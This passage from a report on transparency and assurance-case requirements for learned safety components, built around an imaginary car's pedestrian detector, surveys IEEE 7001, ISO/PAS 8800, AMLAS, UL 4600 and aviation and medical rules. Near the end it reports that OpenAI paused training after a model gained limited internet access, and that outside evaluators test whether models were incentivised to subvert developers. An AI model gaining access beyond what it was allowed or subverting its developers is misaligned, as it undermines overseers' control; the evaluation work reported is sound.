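| Public and bystanders | 1 | 1 and 2 | 2, with level 1 marked as not applicable |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | 3 | 3, plus training data details and test materials |
| Incident investigators | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | 4 | 4 |

A driver cannot read an explanation in the last 1.2 seconds before a collision. The main risk that information can reduce is that she relies on the system too much, for example by assuming it works as well at night as by day. A manual can correct that assumption if it states the conditions in which the detector performs badly.

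Bystanders can do little with information about the detector, but the car films them without their permission, so level 2 is useful because it covers warnings and information about recorded data. Level 1 requires a system to identify itself as autonomous at the start of any interaction. This makes sense for a chatbot, but a person is driving the imaginary car, and it is hard to see what the car should announce to someone crossing the road. The drafter should record why level 1 does not apply.

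Certifiers need a lot of information because a pedestrian the car fails to detect may die, and because certifiers examine the car before anyone is at risk. With the simulation from level 3, they can see how one or two missed frames affect the stopping distance. They also need details of the training data, as well as the materials to repeat the carmaker's tests. The specification should name these items instead of asking for level 5, because the carmaker might be unable to comply with that level. Winfield and colleagues admit that the higher certifier levels may require methods of verifying learning systems that are still being researched.

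Neither of nextVac's reasons for stopping at level 3 for investigators holds for the car. The detector is a learned component, even though its parameters stay fixed on the road, and a street presents far more situations than a hospital corridor. Level 4 is also fairly easy to reach, because the braking controller is an ordinary program that can log the reasons for its decisions. The recorder should run continuously and overwrite old data until an event worth keeping occurs. If it started only when the car braked by itself, it would have no record of a pedestrian the detector missed.

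For lawyers and expert witnesses, levels 1 to 3 in the nextVac example cover certified quality management, an ethical risk assessment and ethical governance processes. Level 4 adds complete audit trails for all of these. After a death, a court may ask who knew that the detector missed 4 per cent of pedestrians at night (an invented figure) and who approved its release. A carmaker that follows ISO 26262 already keeps many of the relevant records, so the extra cost is probably modest.

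### What a level can leave unexplained

The car can reach the highest level for investigators without anyone understanding the detector. Suppose it brakes hard for a shadow and a van hits it from behind. According to the log, the car braked because the detector had marked a pedestrian 14 metres ahead and the time to collision was 1.1 seconds (invented figures). That is the real reason for the braking, and it appears to satisfy level 4. Investigators still cannot tell from the log why the network marked a shadow as a person.

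The same can happen with users. A dashboard message reading "Braked for pedestrian" would arguably meet level 3, but in this case it would be wrong.

Winfield and colleagues ask whether a system is transparent if people can inspect all its parts but cannot understand the behaviour that emerges from them, as may be true of a deep neural network. They leave the question open. The working group disagreed about whether a plain log was enough or the information needed context. An explanation helps the reader, but one generated by the system is an interpretation and may introduce its own errors.

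The paper acknowledges other limits. The group sometimes found it hard to foresee what people would want the information for, and therefore what to require. The standard gives no detailed advice on implementation, and some upper levels depend on techniques that were not ready for use. The group did this partly on purpose, to push designers beyond current good practice. The paper's main defence is that assessing a learning system is still worthwhile, perhaps especially so, if it exposes gaps in transparency.

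Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023), in *AI Watch*, reviewed the October 2021 draft for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre to see how well it would support the EU's AI Act, which was then a proposal. Pairs of experts scored the draft's coverage of the Act's requirements, with 1 meaning full coverage at the best level of detail. The draft scored 0.75 for record keeping, 0.38 for human oversight and 0.22 for transparency towards users. The transparency score is low mainly because the Act specified what the instructions for use should contain, while the draft dealt mostly with interpreting and explaining behaviour. The scores are expert judgements about one proposed law, but they suggest that the draft's logging provisions are the most useful part to borrow.

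The reviewers also criticised the draft for using terms such as "detailed", "appropriate" and "accessible" without defining them precisely enough for assessors to apply them uniformly. This weakens the claim that an assessor only has to check whether something is present, because two assessors can agree that an explanation exists but disagree about whether it is detailed. The reviewers also doubted that anyone could systematically assess the highest levels, such as those that require natural-language explanations.

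Ambitious transparency levels do little harm in a voluntary standard, since a manufacturer can claim a lower level. In a binding safety clause, they could keep a product off the market or encourage the manufacturer to supply something that only looks like an explanation. A drafter should therefore make a level mandatory only if somebody has already shown how to reach it.

The standard has had little visible follow-up. Winfield and colleagues hoped for more precise versions for particular fields, including autonomous vehicles, but IEEE lists no active projects for the working group. Soler Garrido and colleagues recommended using some of the standard's record-keeping content in European standards. A 2026 overview from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the European standards on AI logging, transparency and human oversight as still under development.

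### The costs of disclosure

More information can make a system harder to use. Borg, Bronson and colleagues argue in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* that drivers should not have to deal with separate messages from dozens of assistance systems in a modern car. Explanations can also make people too confident. Winfield and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and others in which data scientists trusted a model too much after receiving tools that explained it.

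Privacy is a particular problem for a camera-based detector. Street images show faces, and Borg and colleagues note that clothing or buildings in the background can reveal someone's religion or politics. The fictional supplier in their study automatically anonymises faces. This could interfere with an investigation, because the network may give a different result on a frame with blurred faces than it gave on the original in the car.

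One compromise is to save the original frames only around certain events, encrypt them, and give only investigators access. These events should include collisions, automatic braking, and hard braking by the driver, since the driver may have braked for someone the detector missed.

Openness can also conflict with security, since secrecy is often the first protection against attack. Anyone who has the detector's parameters can search by computer for clothing patterns that make it overlook people. The parameters and training images are also trade secrets, and may be most of what a supplier has to sell. These are good reasons not to publish them, but much weaker reasons to withhold them from a certifier, who can sign a confidentiality agreement or examine them on the supplier's premises. IEEE 7001 makes this distinction easy to write into a requirement because its levels for different groups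 are independent, so a high level for certifiers does not oblige the carmaker to tell the public anything.

### Applying the EU's checklist to emergency braking

Generic lists of transparency questions can fit a particular product badly. Borg and colleagues tested the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a self-assessment checklist that an expert group appointed by the European Commission published in 2020. They applied it to SMIRK, an open-source research prototype that closely resembles the imaginary car's braking system. When SMIRK's radar detects a possible collision less than 4 seconds away, SMIRK passes a camera image to a neural network and brakes if the network finds a pedestrian. A separate check rejects images that differ too much from the training data.

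The researchers imagined that a supplier called Company X was developing SMIRK for a large carmaker. Two of them drafted the answers, two others revised the draft with ethics in mind, and four industry engineers reviewed it.

ALTAI divides its transparency questions into traceability, explainability and communication. The traceability and explainability questions applied to SMIRK, but the researchers marked the entire communication part as not applicable. SMIRK does not communicate directly with the driver, and nobody is likely to mistake it for a human. They also considered it the carmaker's job to explain the benefits and limits of automation to customers.

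A supplier can safely skip the question about mistaking the system for a person, but the driver still needs to know the system's limits, whoever has to explain them. If the supplier answers "not applicable" to the question about limits and nobody asks the carmaker, the driver may never learn them. The supplier also has to provide the information that the carmaker passes on. For example, Borg and colleagues suggest a dashboard light that shows whether SMIRK is within its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work. The carmaker would decide on the light, but only SMIRK can supply the signal for it.

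The explainability answers are less convincing. Company X plans to log every decision with the camera image and radar data, and to track each version of the training data. With these records, it could realistically reproduce an output. The researchers also expect it to identify which training data were decisive, but they name no method. A "yes" to ALTAI's explainability question could therefore hide the same gap as a level 4 log. The study is also a self-assessment of a partly hypothetical product by people who helped develop it, so it is better evidence of how well the questions fit than of whether SMIRK should pass.

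Borg and colleagues recommend separate versions of ALTAI for different stages of development, and less repetition, since its questions on auditability largely duplicate those on transparency. They also want adaptations for individual industries, like ISO 26262 in functional safety. Until such versions exist, a drafter can use a generic list as a source of questions and, for each item that applies, note who must tell whom. If the imaginary carmaker bought its detector from a supplier, the supplier would have to tell the carmaker the miss rate at night, and the carmaker would have to give the driver a plain warning in the manual.

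## Requiring an argument backed by evidence: road vehicle and industrial standards

After deciding who needs which information, a drafter must choose what the developer has to do to provide it. The most open kind of clause lets the developer choose the methods but requires an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety engineers often call this a safety case. For the imaginary car, the clause could be a single sentence: "The developer shall provide an assurance case showing that the pedestrian detector meets the safety requirements allocated to it."

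This clause avoids the problem identified in audits of ISO 26262 because it doesn't prescribe a code review or coverage figure that is meaningless for a neural network. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for autonomous systems for the British defence laboratory Dstl, see such clauses becoming more common wherever the technology is new. The nuclear industry took a similar approach earlier.

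### A small argument about driving at night

Engineers in many industries draw these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, as boxes joined by arrows. The table presents one branch of an argument for the car as text, and all its figures are invented.

| Element | What it does | Example for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States what the reader should accept | The detector finds pedestrians reliably enough for emergency braking |
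| Context | Fixes the conditions in which the claim holds | Roads with a limit of 50 km/h or less, no snow, version 7 of the parameters |
| Strategy | Explains how the developer splits the claim | Treat daylight, lit streets at night and unlit streets at night separately |
| Sub-claim | States one of the resulting smaller claims | On unlit streets at night, the detector misses at most 5 per cent of pedestrians |
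| Evidence | Supports the sub-claim | In a test with 5,000 pedestrians on unlit streets, the detector missed 200, or 4 per cent |

An assessor can question each row. The context specifies version 7, so the test result is not direct evidence about version 8. The strategy leaves out dusk. The 4 per cent result is below the 5 per cent limit, but somebody still has to show that this limit is strict enough for emergency braking and that the test streets resemble the ones where people will drive.

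Bloomfield and colleagues use a similar notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence, in which a "side claim" justifies each step. Here, one side claim would be that the three lighting conditions together cover every condition in the car's operational design domain. They often leave side claims out of their diagrams to save space, but say a real case must spell them out. A drafter should insist on explicit side claims, because dusk would be easy to overlook in a diagram that shows only the three branches.

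### How ISO/PAS 8800 uses the argument

ISO/PAS 8800, the AI specification for road vehicles, centres on an argument backed by evidence. According to ISO's August 2024 draft, AI has too many uses in cars, and changes too fast, for anyone to write detailed requirements that would guarantee a low enough risk. The draft therefore concentrates on principles for building an assurance argument for each project.

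ISO/PAS 8800 extends two older standards. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken camera cable. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, deals with the harm a system can do when nothing in it is broken but it isn't good enough for the situation. For example, a working detector might miss a man in fog. ISO 21448 covers systems whose safety depends on sensing the surroundings correctly, including emergency braking. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers AI in other systems, such as an engine control unit.

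The specification adds a causal model of how AI goes wrong. The bus shelters from the earlier example can illustrate it:

1. The root cause is a training set in which people rarely stand in front of posters.
2. Training on that set leaves a functional insufficiency, a weakness that is always present in the detector but usually does no harm.
3. A woman waits in front of a life-size advertisement, which is the triggering condition.
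4. The detector fails to mark her, which is the AI error.
5. If she steps into the road and the rest of the system doesn't compensate, the car fails to brake.

This chain partly restores traceability. The developer can link a known weakness to a requirement on the training data, and that requirement to a test with people in front of posters. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) restates the rule that each refined safety requirement must trace either to something outside the AI system, such as a vehicle-level requirement or a critical scenario, or to possible root causes and triggering conditions.

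The safety life cycle starts when the vehicle team allocates safety requirements to the AI system. The developers refine these requirements, choose a technology and an architecture, specify and check the data, train the model, and then verify and validate it. They may return to an earlier step at any point. If the system meets its requirements only in part of its input space, for example in all conditions except heavy fog, they must report this to the vehicle team, which can then restrict where the car uses the function. The draft also provides for monitoring the system in the field after release and periodically re-evaluating the argument.

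Explainability has a minor role in the specification. It is one of the safety-related properties that the specification takes from the general AI properties in ISO/IEC 22989. An annex of the draft lists saliency maps, which highlight the image regions that most influenced an output, as a possible measure during training, but the annex is informative, so its measures are not mandatory. The mandatory requirements that Hawkins restates do not include explaining the model's outputs. A developer may use explanations to support a claim but does not have to.

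### The missing link to integrity levels

ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't cover hazard and risk analysis, which it leaves to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. More awkwardly, it doesn't define how an AI system can achieve a given ASIL, the integrity level from ISO 26262, as CARIAD's *Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025) points out. A carmaker may therefore know that emergency braking needs, say, ASIL C, but find no table that distinguishes the evidence needed for ASIL C from the evidence needed for ASIL B.

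CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, proposes filling the gap by adding three phases to the life cycle, for preparing data, training the model and deploying it. The output of each phase must have certain properties, such as robustness, handling of uncertainty and interpretability, and developers test for these with methods designed for machine learning. The more effective the test methods, the higher the level the component can reach. This idea comes from IEC 61508, which grades techniques by their rigour.

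Development teams at Volkswagen already use the scheme, and one developer there credits it with revealing gaps in a model's data, but CARIAD publishes no figures. The grading is the hard part. Decades of experience support treating branch coverage as stricter than statement coverage, but there is much less experience to justify rating one robustness test as adequate for ASIL D and another only for ASIL B. Until a standard settles these grades, a clause that demands an assurance case should also require the developer to explain why the evidence is strong enough for the level claimed.

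### BSI's stop sign example, step by step

Hawkins, of the University of York, wrote his use case for BSI to show how the parts work together. The component finds road signs in camera images for a self-driving vehicle, and the use case focuses on stop signs.

**Scope.** Ordinary software first cleans up each image and can reject it, for example if it is too dark. The learned component then draws boxes around objects and labels them. Other software combines these results with further information and decides what the vehicle does. The team defines the input space by the roads and weather the vehicle will meet and by technical features of the images, such as resolution.

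**Safety requirements.** The vehicle-level analysis sets a maximum number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. The team derives three requirements from this limit, the frame rate and the braking distance. When a stop sign on the vehicle's path is within 80 metres, the component must detect it in 95 per cent of frames. It must estimate the sign's position to within 1.2 metres. The third requirement limits false detections.

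Very different detectors can meet the 95 per cent requirement. Suppose the vehicle records 40 frames (an invented figure) of each sign as it approaches, which makes 800 frames for 20 signs. A detector that misses two frames of every sign scores 95 per cent, and the vehicle can still stop each time. A detector that detects 19 signs in every frame but never detects the twentieth gets the same score. The requirement needs a limit on missed frames for each sign as well as an average.

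The requirement on false detections is ambiguous. Where no sign exists, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This may mean that the component must report nothing in more than 99 per cent of such frames, or that it must never report a sign with more than 99 per cent confidence. Each reading would need a different test.

**Machine learning requirements.** Developers can't train a network on a requirement stated in metres, so the team translates the three requirements into one score, mean average precision. The score combines how many signs the component finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well its boxes fit the signs, and it must be at least 0.90. A second requirement is that the component reaches this minimum across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

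The fit of a box is its intersection over union:

IoU = area of overlap / area covered by either box

If two square boxes with 40-pixel sides are offset horizontally by 10 pixels, they overlap in 30 × 40 = 1,200 pixels and together cover 1,600 + 1,600 − 1,200 = 2,000, so their IoU is 0.6. IoU doesn't measure distance in metres, and 10 pixels correspond to a longer distance when the sign is farther away. Hawkins therefore requires the team to calculate real distances from the video and show that the score ensures the 1.2-metre limit is met. He doesn't include this calculation, the step an assessor would most want to see.

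**Data.** The team writes requirements for four qualities of the data:

- For relevance, the images must represent those from the vehicle's own camera and show signs found on UK roads.
- For accuracy, each box must contain the entire sign, even where something hides part of it.
- For balance, every type of sign must appear equally often.
- For completeness, the data must include each viable combination of the listed conditions.

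The roughly 52,000 images come from German roads and show 43 types of sign. The team removes signs that UK drivers never see and argues that the German camera is comparable, with the same resolution. It merges rare warnings about particular animals into a single class and adds synthetic images because too few of the real ones show heavy rain.

The completeness requirement is hard to meet. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each, and light, obscuration and damage have three each, which gives 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations. One image of each combination for each of the 43 signs would make 74,304 images, more than the whole collection. Some combinations can't occur, and synthetic images fill some gaps, but an assessor should ask which combinations still have no images.

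**Training.** The developers start from a network that an autonomous truck already used and train it further, which takes fewer resources than starting from scratch. They produce many candidates, test them on a fifth of the images, set aside for this purpose, and discard those that fail the two machine learning requirements. From the rest, they choose a model with the best trade-off between missed signs and false alarms, and they record their reasons in a development log.

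**Verification.** People who took no part in development assembled a separate set of images showing extreme conditions and difficult combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. Fog is a particular problem for this vehicle's sensor, so the tests aim to show that the component performs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. In the tests, the chosen model keeps its score of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5.

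The evidence doesn't yet support that claim. Hawkins describes no test of human drivers, and he doesn't relate 0.5 on the haze scale to the "high" fog that the requirement includes. He presents the example as a single pass through the life cycle, and notes that after verification a team might restrict the system to a certain level of fog. Still, a reader who sees a claim about human drivers next to a precise test result could easily assume that the result proves the claim.

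Each phase of the example produces a fragment of the assurance argument. The argument depends only on how the developers made the component and how it behaves in tests, and nobody explains how the network recognises a stop sign.

### AMLAS and the place of interpretability

The University of York had already published a more general method. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, take examples from cancer screening and aircraft as well as cars. A maker of warehouse robots could use AMLAS too, which is helpful while TS 22440 remains unpublished. The method has six stages:

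1. In **scoping**, safety engineers decide which system requirements the learned component must meet. One example is that, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component shall identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct position.
2. In **safety requirements**, they turn this into something measurable. A box may be no more than 10 per cent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. Requirements for performance and robustness are compulsory.
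3. In **data management**, the team specifies and gathers separate data for development, internal testing and verification. Those who gather the verification data look for realistic ways to make the model fail, and keep what they find from the developers.
4. In **model learning**, developers choose a type of model, train candidates, test them and log the reasons for their decisions.
5. In **verification**, people sufficiently independent of the developers check every safety requirement by testing, mathematical proof or both.
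6. In **deployment**, engineers integrate the model, test the whole system in realistic scenarios, and monitor its outputs and the assumptions behind it.

Each stage ends with an argument pattern, a template of claims with blanks for the project's own evidence. The developers therefore build the safety case alongside the component, so a team that finds a gap in its argument at stage 3 can still collect more images.

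Interpretability, meaning roughly that people can understand how a model reaches its results, first appears at stage 2 of AMLAS. Hawkins and colleagues call it a "soft constraint" that may be crucial to whether people accept a component. It can become a safety requirement only if the developer clearly links it to a safety outcome. The argument splits the claim that the model meets its safety requirements into branches for performance and robustness, and the developer may add one for interpretability where relevant. AMLAS leaves the interpretability branch undeveloped, although a separate argument pattern for it exists.

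For the pedestrian detector, this condition usefully rules out explanations meant for the driver during emergency braking, when she has no time to read them. But the carmaker's engineers might use saliency maps to decide whether a retrained detector is ready for release. A misleading map could then lead them to release a dangerous version, so the argument would need a claim that the maps are reliable.

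The interpretability requirement has to be verified at stage 5, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest that this may need human evaluators. Their example is DeepMind's system for diagnosing eye disease, which turns a retinal scan into a map of labelled regions before making a diagnosis. Testers could show clinicians these maps without the diagnosis to find out whether the maps are understandable by themselves, but this would not establish the maps' fidelity.

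### UL 4600

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, also requires a safety case. Bloomfield and colleagues cite it as an example of a standard that specifies outcomes but not how to achieve them. UL published the third edition in March 2023.

UL 4600's main addition is a long list of topics that the safety case has to address. For machine learning, they include the training data, the validation of the trained model, its robustness to variation in the input and any changes to it after release. The standard sets no pass mark for these. A carmaker has to address robustness, for example, but it could acknowledge that its detector is weak at dusk and argue that the car is safe because it doesn't drive at dusk.

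UL 4600 was written for vehicles without a human driver, and the imaginary car has one, but a drafter can still borrow the standard's technique of listing compulsory topics. Such a list takes little effort and makes omissions visible.

### When a good argument hides weak evidence

Under an open clause, two competent assessors may reach opposite conclusions about the same case. In the stop sign example, one assessor might accept the German camera because its resolution matches, while another might demand proof that the two cameras produce similar images at night. ISO/PAS 8800 requires a justification, and both could say they applied the standard correctly.

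A case can also be persuasive and wrong. AMLAS includes an example in which a pedestrian detector has a required accuracy of 80 per cent, and the system compensates for errors in single frames by following the majority of several consecutive ones. With five frames and independent errors, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

An argument could claim that using five consecutive frames improves detection from 80 to 94 per cent. The arithmetic is correct if the frames are independent, but consecutive frames are almost identical. If the detector misses a man because he is carrying a large box, it will probably miss him in all five frames, and the true figure could be close to 80 per cent. A busy assessor may not question the assumption of independence.

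The best-known failure of a safety case involved a British military patrol aircraft, a Nimrod, that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, so the work became a paperwork exercise. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objected more generally in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. She would rather have them look for ways in which it is unsafe.

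Bloomfield and colleagues accept that a case can be incomplete or biased, so they use "defeaters", which are explicit reasons to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of the claim. For the claim about unlit streets, it could be a second test in which the detector missed 9 per cent of pedestrians. An undercutting defeater only weakens the support for the claim. If the carmaker took its test images on the same streets as its training images, the 4 per cent figure may hold only on those streets (both figures are invented). The developer has to answer each defeater with new evidence or a changed claim, and the answer becomes part of the case. Reviewers can also write a counter-case, which argues that the system is unsafe.

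This largely meets Leveson's objection if the right people do it. A team that believes in its product will probably list doubts it can already answer, so someone independent should write the counter-case, at least at the higher integrity levels. Defeaters are less useful for getting assessors to agree. Bloomfield and colleagues describe calculating the confidence that remains after all the doubts as a research topic, and in many situations people simply judge whether the remaining doubts are significant.

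Adding a few fixed obligations to the open clause would narrow the range of acceptable arguments without restricting the choice of technology. AMLAS requires at least one verification activity for every safety requirement, and ISO/PAS 8800 requires pass/fail criteria for every test case of an AI component. A drafter could also require the developer to state the strongest known reasons to doubt each claim.

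### Safety cases for general AI systems

AI companies and governments now want similar arguments for systems with no single task, such as chatbots and software agents. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about safety cases for the most advanced models as still in its early stages.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and explains why the traditional safety case fits these systems badly. Developers discover what a general model can do only after training it. Many of its tasks have no agreed right answer, so developers often argue that the model is no worse than whatever people used before. A supplier may also change a model without telling the companies that build on it. A safety case is much easier to make for the pedestrian detector, which has one task, labelled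 test images and parameters that stay fixed on the road.

Lee and colleagues respond with reusable templates, including one for comparison with an existing system and another for updates. They illustrate them with a government system that evaluates tenders. The templates may make cases easier to compare, but the choice of baseline still matters, since claiming that a new system is no less safe than the old one is weak if nobody measured the old one's safety.

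In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, also set out how a developer could make a safety case for a training run. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure this would be enough but thought it would be far better than existing practice if OpenAI implemented it fully. OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. According to Singh, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, the company resumed training on 1 October with additional safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release.

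thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that an outside team from Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI testing four of the claims, including that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. Apollo will publish its conclusions, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for those conclusions. Apollo may then explain how the missing material affects what readers can judge for themselves.

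## Requiring fixed objectives or fixed information: aviation, medical devices and EU law

Assessors can disagree about an assurance case because the developer chooses what to argue. Drafters of a standard can narrow that choice by listing objectives every developer must meet and accepted ways of meeting them, as aviation does. Or they can list the information every developer must hand over, as EU law and medical device regulators mostly do for transparency.

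For the imaginary car, an objective might read: "The developer shall show that the training images cover the operational design domain." An information clause might read: "The developer shall state where the training images came from." A carmaker whose images all came from Spain in summer could comply with the information clause by saying so, but would fail the objective if it sold the car in Norway.

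### Tracing aircraft code to requirements

DO-178C is the main standard for aircraft software. RTCA, an American standards body, published it in 2011, and the European equivalent is ED-12C. Regulators recognise it as an acceptable means of compliance, so a manufacturer may use another method if it convinces the regulator that the method is adequate.

The standard has five software levels, from A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives and level D has 26. Developers write high-level requirements, refine them into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and then write the code. They must be able to trace each step in both directions.

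Tracing code back to requirements protects against unintended behaviour, because a line of code that traces to no requirement may do something nobody asked for. Structural coverage serves the same purpose. If tests derived from the requirements never run a piece of code, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there.

This method fails for a learned component, whose behaviour comes from data. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) lists explainability among seven main challenges for certification. The working group that wrote it included engineers from Airbus, Renault and the French railway SNCF.

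DO-178C allows configuration data, which it calls "parameter data items", but the manufacturer has to show that each item has the correct value according to the requirements. A manufacturer might try to treat trained parameters as configuration data, but no requirement gives the correct value of an individual parameter in a neural network, the way one can give the capacity of a fuel tank.

### EASA's learning assurance

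The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed a substitute, which it calls learning assurance, in a concept paper whose second issue appeared in March 2024. Developers look for errors throughout the learning process, correct them, and show that the model also works on inputs outside its training data.

EASA draws the process as a W, which is roughly a V model with a second round of verification. The developers of the pedestrian detector would start with its requirements and describe the operational design domain in measurable terms, such as light level and distance. They would then set requirements for the data, collect separate sets for training and testing, train the model and test it against the detector's requirements.

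Next, engineers convert the trained model to run on the car's processor, often by rounding its parameters to save memory. The converted model may miss a pedestrian whom the original barely detected, so the team tests the model again after conversion. An independent reviewer also checks the work on data and training.

One objective asks for a quantified generalisation bound, which limits how badly the model may perform on new inputs. In the invented test on unlit streets, the detector missed 200 of 5,000 pedestrians, against a permitted 5 per cent. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit on the true miss rate:

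p + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here p is the observed miss rate, n is the number of pedestrians and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. With δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.04 + 0.021, or 6.1 per cent, so the detector fails. An exact binomial calculation at the same confidence gives a limit of about 4.7 per cent, so the detector passes.

Both calculations are valid if the 5,000 encounters are independent and typical of the roads where people will drive. Hoeffding's limit is higher because his formula also holds for many other kinds of measurement. An accepted means of compliance could specify in advance which calculation to use. Under an open clause, the developer and the assessor might argue over the choice in every project.

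Learning assurance restores only some traceability. An assessor can trace a requirement about cyclists to the cyclist images and then to the tests with cyclists, but not to particular model parameters. In conventional software, a line of code that traces to no requirement can reveal unintended behaviour, but learning assurance has no equivalent check. Robustness tests may reveal such behaviour, but only if they include inputs that trigger it. EASA lists the limits of human comprehension among the challenges of machine learning, and has observed that aviation's high safety standards push some applicants back towards AI based on explicit knowledge.

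### Explanations for engineers, investigators and crews

EASA's concept paper treats explanations for developers and investigators as part of AI assurance, and explanations for pilots and other users as a matter of human factors. This division makes sense because an investigator may have months to study a log, while a pilot may have seconds to react.

The applicant has to identify who needs explanations when studying the system before or after its use, what they need, and which methods will provide the explanations. The system should also monitor whether its inputs lie within the operational design domain and whether its confidence is high enough. It must record enough data for someone to explain its behaviour later.

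In the imaginary car, the recorder could store a warning that a camera image was darker than anything in the training set. The warning would help an investigator, but it wouldn't show that darkness caused the detector to miss someone. A manufacturer can meet the monitoring and recording objectives without understanding the network.

Under the objectives for crews, an explanation should be clear, suit the user's expertise and arrive when the user has time for it. The user should be able to ask for more detail, and the applicant must ensure that the explanation is valid.

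One of the paper's use cases is a system that uses camera images to guide landings. On final approach, a pilot could probably use a warning that the system's estimate of the runway's position was uncertain. A picture of the pixels that most influenced the estimate would be a distraction, though an engineer might find it useful after the flight.

Under these objectives, the applicant describes the need for an explanation and then shows that the system meets it. An applicant who understates the need can meet the objectives easily, so the regulator has to review the stated need as carefully as the explanation.

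### What aviation applicants can use in December 2026

EASA describes the objectives in the 2024 paper as usable but not definitive guidance, and following them doesn't guarantee approval. They can still matter in practice, because the agency may refer to them in an individual certification project.

EASA followed with a formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The notice contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness and acceptable means of compliance. EASA wrote it in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

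*Navigating the Runway*, from the trade publisher Halldale, quotes the agency as saying that the proposal classifies AI systems by their level of authority and adjusts the requirements to their effect on safety. A second proposal is supposed to connect this general framework to existing aviation rules. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* says that the consultation ends in February 2026 and that the second proposal is planned for the same year. It lists Boeing, Thales, Amazon and the US Federal Aviation Administration among the members of the rulemaking group.

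In September 2026, EASA still presented the framework to a conference of aviation authorities as a notice of proposed amendment (EASA, 2026). A drafter can therefore borrow its wording but shouldn't cite it as adopted law.

EASA (2026) has also proposed a third issue of its concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. The second issue covers only systems that assist people or work with them. The third would add reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and "advanced automation", where the human user may not be present. Emergency braking would be hard to place on this scale of automation because a driver can in theory override it but has about a second to do so.

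The aviation industry has been writing its own standard, which SAE International will call ARP6983 and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, will call ED-324. Its drafts cover models that finish learning before they enter service. Under these drafts, the training team gives software engineers a description complete enough to reproduce the model, and the engineers can then trace their code to that description.

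With this approach, DO-178C still applies to the program that runs the network. The approach doesn't explain the parameters, which are now part of the description. An assessor could confirm that the aircraft contains exactly the network the team trained and still not know why the network mistakes a taxiway for a runway.

The joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, was unfinished when EASA wrote the 2024 paper. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* still listed the working group as a partner in November 2025, and the summary of EASA's September 2026 conference paper does not mention a finished standard. This suggests that the standard was not yet an accepted means of compliance, but a drafter should check both publishers' catalogues before citing it.

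### What medical device makers disclose

In June 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the British regulator MHRA published joint principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The regulators ask manufacturers to communicate appropriate information clearly, including a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. A manufacturer can therefore follow the principles without explaining how a neural network reaches its results if no explanation is available.

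The principles also cover who needs the information, why they need it, and where and when they should receive it. For example, software that looks for collapsed lungs in X-rays might find 94 per cent of them overall but only 81 per cent on images from portable machines (invented figures). A radiologist needs the lower figure on the screen when a portable image comes in, while a hospital manager needs it before buying the software.

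These principles are not binding. The FDA has more influence when a company applies to sell a device, because its reviewers can ask for missing information or refuse the application. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance recommends that applications describe the model's inputs, outputs, architecture and training, state where the data came from, and report test results for relevant groups of patients. When the FDA has approved certain model changes in advance, users should know that the device may change.

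The draft also suggests a model card, a short public summary of what a model does, how well it performs and where its limits are. A model card would suit the pedestrian detector too, as long as it gave the miss rate at night separately. The main weakness of a model card is that it can include only limitations the manufacturer has found and is willing to publish.

### A proposal to use explanations as clinical safety evidence

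England's National Health Service (NHS) has two clinical safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products. Both require a hazard log and a clinical safety case. Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, argues that the standards don't define what evidence to provide about a model's transparency or drift.

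Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, proposes to put the output of explanation methods into documents that the standards already require. He suggests five checkpoints:

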